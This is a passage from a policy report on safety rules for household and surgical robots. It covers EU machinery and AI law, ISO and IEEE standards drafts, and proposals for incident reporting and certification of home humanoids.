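It is hard to tell from the counts alone whether surgical robots were becoming more dangerous, because the number of operations rose along with the number of reports. The reports don't include the number of operations, so the researchers estimated it from other sources. They found that the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

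Even that rate is uncertain. Hospitals fail to report some events, and lawsuits and news coverage can prompt a burst of reports about old ones. The disease or the surgeon, rather than the robot, may have harmed the patient. The FDA warns against using its reports to calculate how often events happen or to compare devices.

The injury rate for surgical robots cannot be applied to home robots, because a trained surgeon controls a surgical robot throughout. Reports on home robots would have the same problem as the surgical reports, so a regulator would need records of running hours from the start, preferably with a separate count of the hours when a child was nearby.

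### What applies to a household robot in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers household robots. The maker must assess the risks, including those from any learning the robot is meant to do after sale, and declare that the robot meets the safety requirements. The maker can do this itself for most machines, but it needs an outside assessor if the machine uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function.

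For example, the maker of a tidying robot can probably do its own assessment if the learned policy controls only how the robot picks up toys and a conventional circuit stops the arm. If a learning system detects children and controls when the robot stops, the maker probably needs an outside assessor.

The regulation also requires records that would help investigators after an unexpected failure. Machines must log which versions of safety software the maker has installed, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. Where software performs a safety function, data about its safety decisions must remain available for a year. Authorities can request these records, but the maker does not have to send them regular totals of near misses. The separate General Product Safety Regulation requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone.

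The EU's AI Act has stronger duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk:

- **Article 60** allows trials in real conditions under a plan that the authorities approve. A trial normally lasts up to six months, with one possible extension of six months, and participants must generally give informed consent.
- **Article 72** requires the maker to collect and analyse evidence about the system throughout its lifetime.
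- **Article 73** requires the maker to report serious incidents within 15 days at most, or ten if someone has died.

Most household robots appear to fall outside these articles, though the articles would suit them well. Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and housework is not on it. AI in a machine could also count as high-risk, but only if it had a safety role and the machine needed an outside assessment. The simpler tidying robot would not have met those conditions, even under the original rules.

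The EU's 2026 Omnibus, in force since 27 July, then delayed the Act's duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also appears to take machinery out of the Act's direct scope and let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. A company launching a tidying robot in early 2027 should therefore plan around machinery and product safety law. If the robot also scored a paid cleaner's work, that function could still be high-risk, because managing workers is one of the listed uses.

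A maker could test a robot's learned policy in European homes without the approved plan, stopping conditions or incident deadlines that the AI Act requires when testing hiring software. Privacy law would still apply to the recordings.

### ISO standards for industrial, service and balancing robots

Safety standards can fill in technical details that laws leave out. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

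| Standard | Robots covered | Stage | Use after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the work cells around them | Published in 2025 | Covers robots that a company remanufactures or rebuilds |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots in homes and businesses, but not in industry or medicine | Final draft in June 2026 | No incident reporting in its stated scope |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 | Leaves integration into a workplace to a planned second part |

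The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to complete. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) lists the edition's main changes as clearer requirements for safety controls, new robot classes with their own tests, cybersecurity rules, and the inclusion of earlier guidance on robots that work close to people.

The revision of ISO 13482 is the most relevant to homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), excluded requirements for service robots in road traffic and for carrying people. The new edition may already be out, since *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, refers to a 2026 version.

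Neither of the last two standards fully covers a home humanoid. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that may become unstable when they lose power, but it excludes household use and refers to standards such as ISO 13482 instead. A fall is at least as dangerous in a living room, where people have less training and less space. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. An industrial humanoid could therefore come under the standard only when its learned policy takes over from a teleoperator.

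ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It may reduce such gaps, but it is at an earlier stage than the other two drafts.

All these standards mainly cover how companies design, build and install robots. Their stated scopes don't include collecting reports of near misses from robots in service or retesting a policy after each update. A maker could follow them and still have no way to notice that families had started leaving toddlers alone with the robot.

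*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes gaps that an IEEE study group found in how standards classify humanoids, test their stability and deal with their interactions with people. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without power. Limits on contact force, for example, do not cover a robot that falls on someone it was not touching, and the average humanoid in the group's data weighs 66 kilograms.

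The group wants an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. It suggests that ASTM, another standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. It makes sense to settle test methods before thresholds, because a limit on how often a robot may fall is of little use until everyone tests falls in the same way.

China is working on a broader set of standards. A committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoids and embodied AI in early 2026, covering parts, computing, complete robots and applications, with a separate section on safety and ethics. The framework organises the standards China plans to write, but does not itself set pass marks, such as one for a robot that falls near a child.

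### Certification and a shared incident database

Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, and clearer rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. Ingold proposes stricter requirements for robots with arms, and the strictest for humanoids that care for people. He also wants companies to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations and unexpected behaviour, though he notes it is unclear which American agency would receive the reports.

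NHTSA estimates that companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports. That is roughly 175 hours for each of about 110 companies, or a month's work for one person, which is a small amount of work for the main federal record of driverless crashes. Reporting near misses would take more time. If 1,000 tidying robots had 240 near misses a month and each report took two hours, the maker would need three full-time employees to write them. Makers would spend much less time on reports if regulators required full reports for injuries and only monthly totals, with running hours, for near misses.

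Certification is a bigger burden, especially for a small company that retrains its policy every month. Ingold accepts that assessment before sale could put American companies at a disadvantage. He suggests borrowing the FDA's "predetermined change control plans", under which the agency approves certain kinds of software change in advance. A plan for the tidying robot might allow monthly retraining on new toys, as long as speed and force stay the same and the new policy passes a fixed set of tests. A version that could carry hot drinks would need a new assessment.

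Companies worry that reports will reveal their methods to rivals or help people sue them, and footage from a home may expose a family's private life. American aviation handles a similar problem with a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Robot makers could share near misses in the same way, but when someone is injured, the public needs to know which company's robot was involved, as the Cruise case showed.

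Compulsory safety tests for robots may be premature, because robots are changing quickly and experts have not agreed on how to test a humanoid's balance. A test written now could favour today's designs or lead parents to think that a certified robot is safe with a toddler. Even for driverless cars, the US has no federal performance test. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on how to assess these cars, and in July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year research programme to support such standards. Overlapping rules can also confuse companies. Perlo and colleagues give the EU's AI and machinery laws as an example.

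This is a good argument against detailed certification of home humanoids in 2027, but not against incident reporting, because regulators need reports to find out which tests to require. Rules also take time to write. California opened its proposal to public comment in April 2025 and held two more rounds before adopting the final version a year later, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). If regulators wait for the first serious injury before designing a reporting form, thousands more robots may be in homes by the time companies have to use it.

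A shared database would be useful only if companies recorded events in the same way. For a home robot, each injury report should include the software version, the task, who was nearby, whether a remote operator was in control, and what happened after the first contact. Each company should also report how many hours its robots ran.

Driverless cars may soon have a national system of this kind. According to Mondaq, the US transport secretary asked Congress in July 2026 for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A single set of federal rules would spare companies from reporting the same crash in several formats. But if those rules replaced California's without requiring companies to report mileage and hard braking, regulators would know less than they do now.
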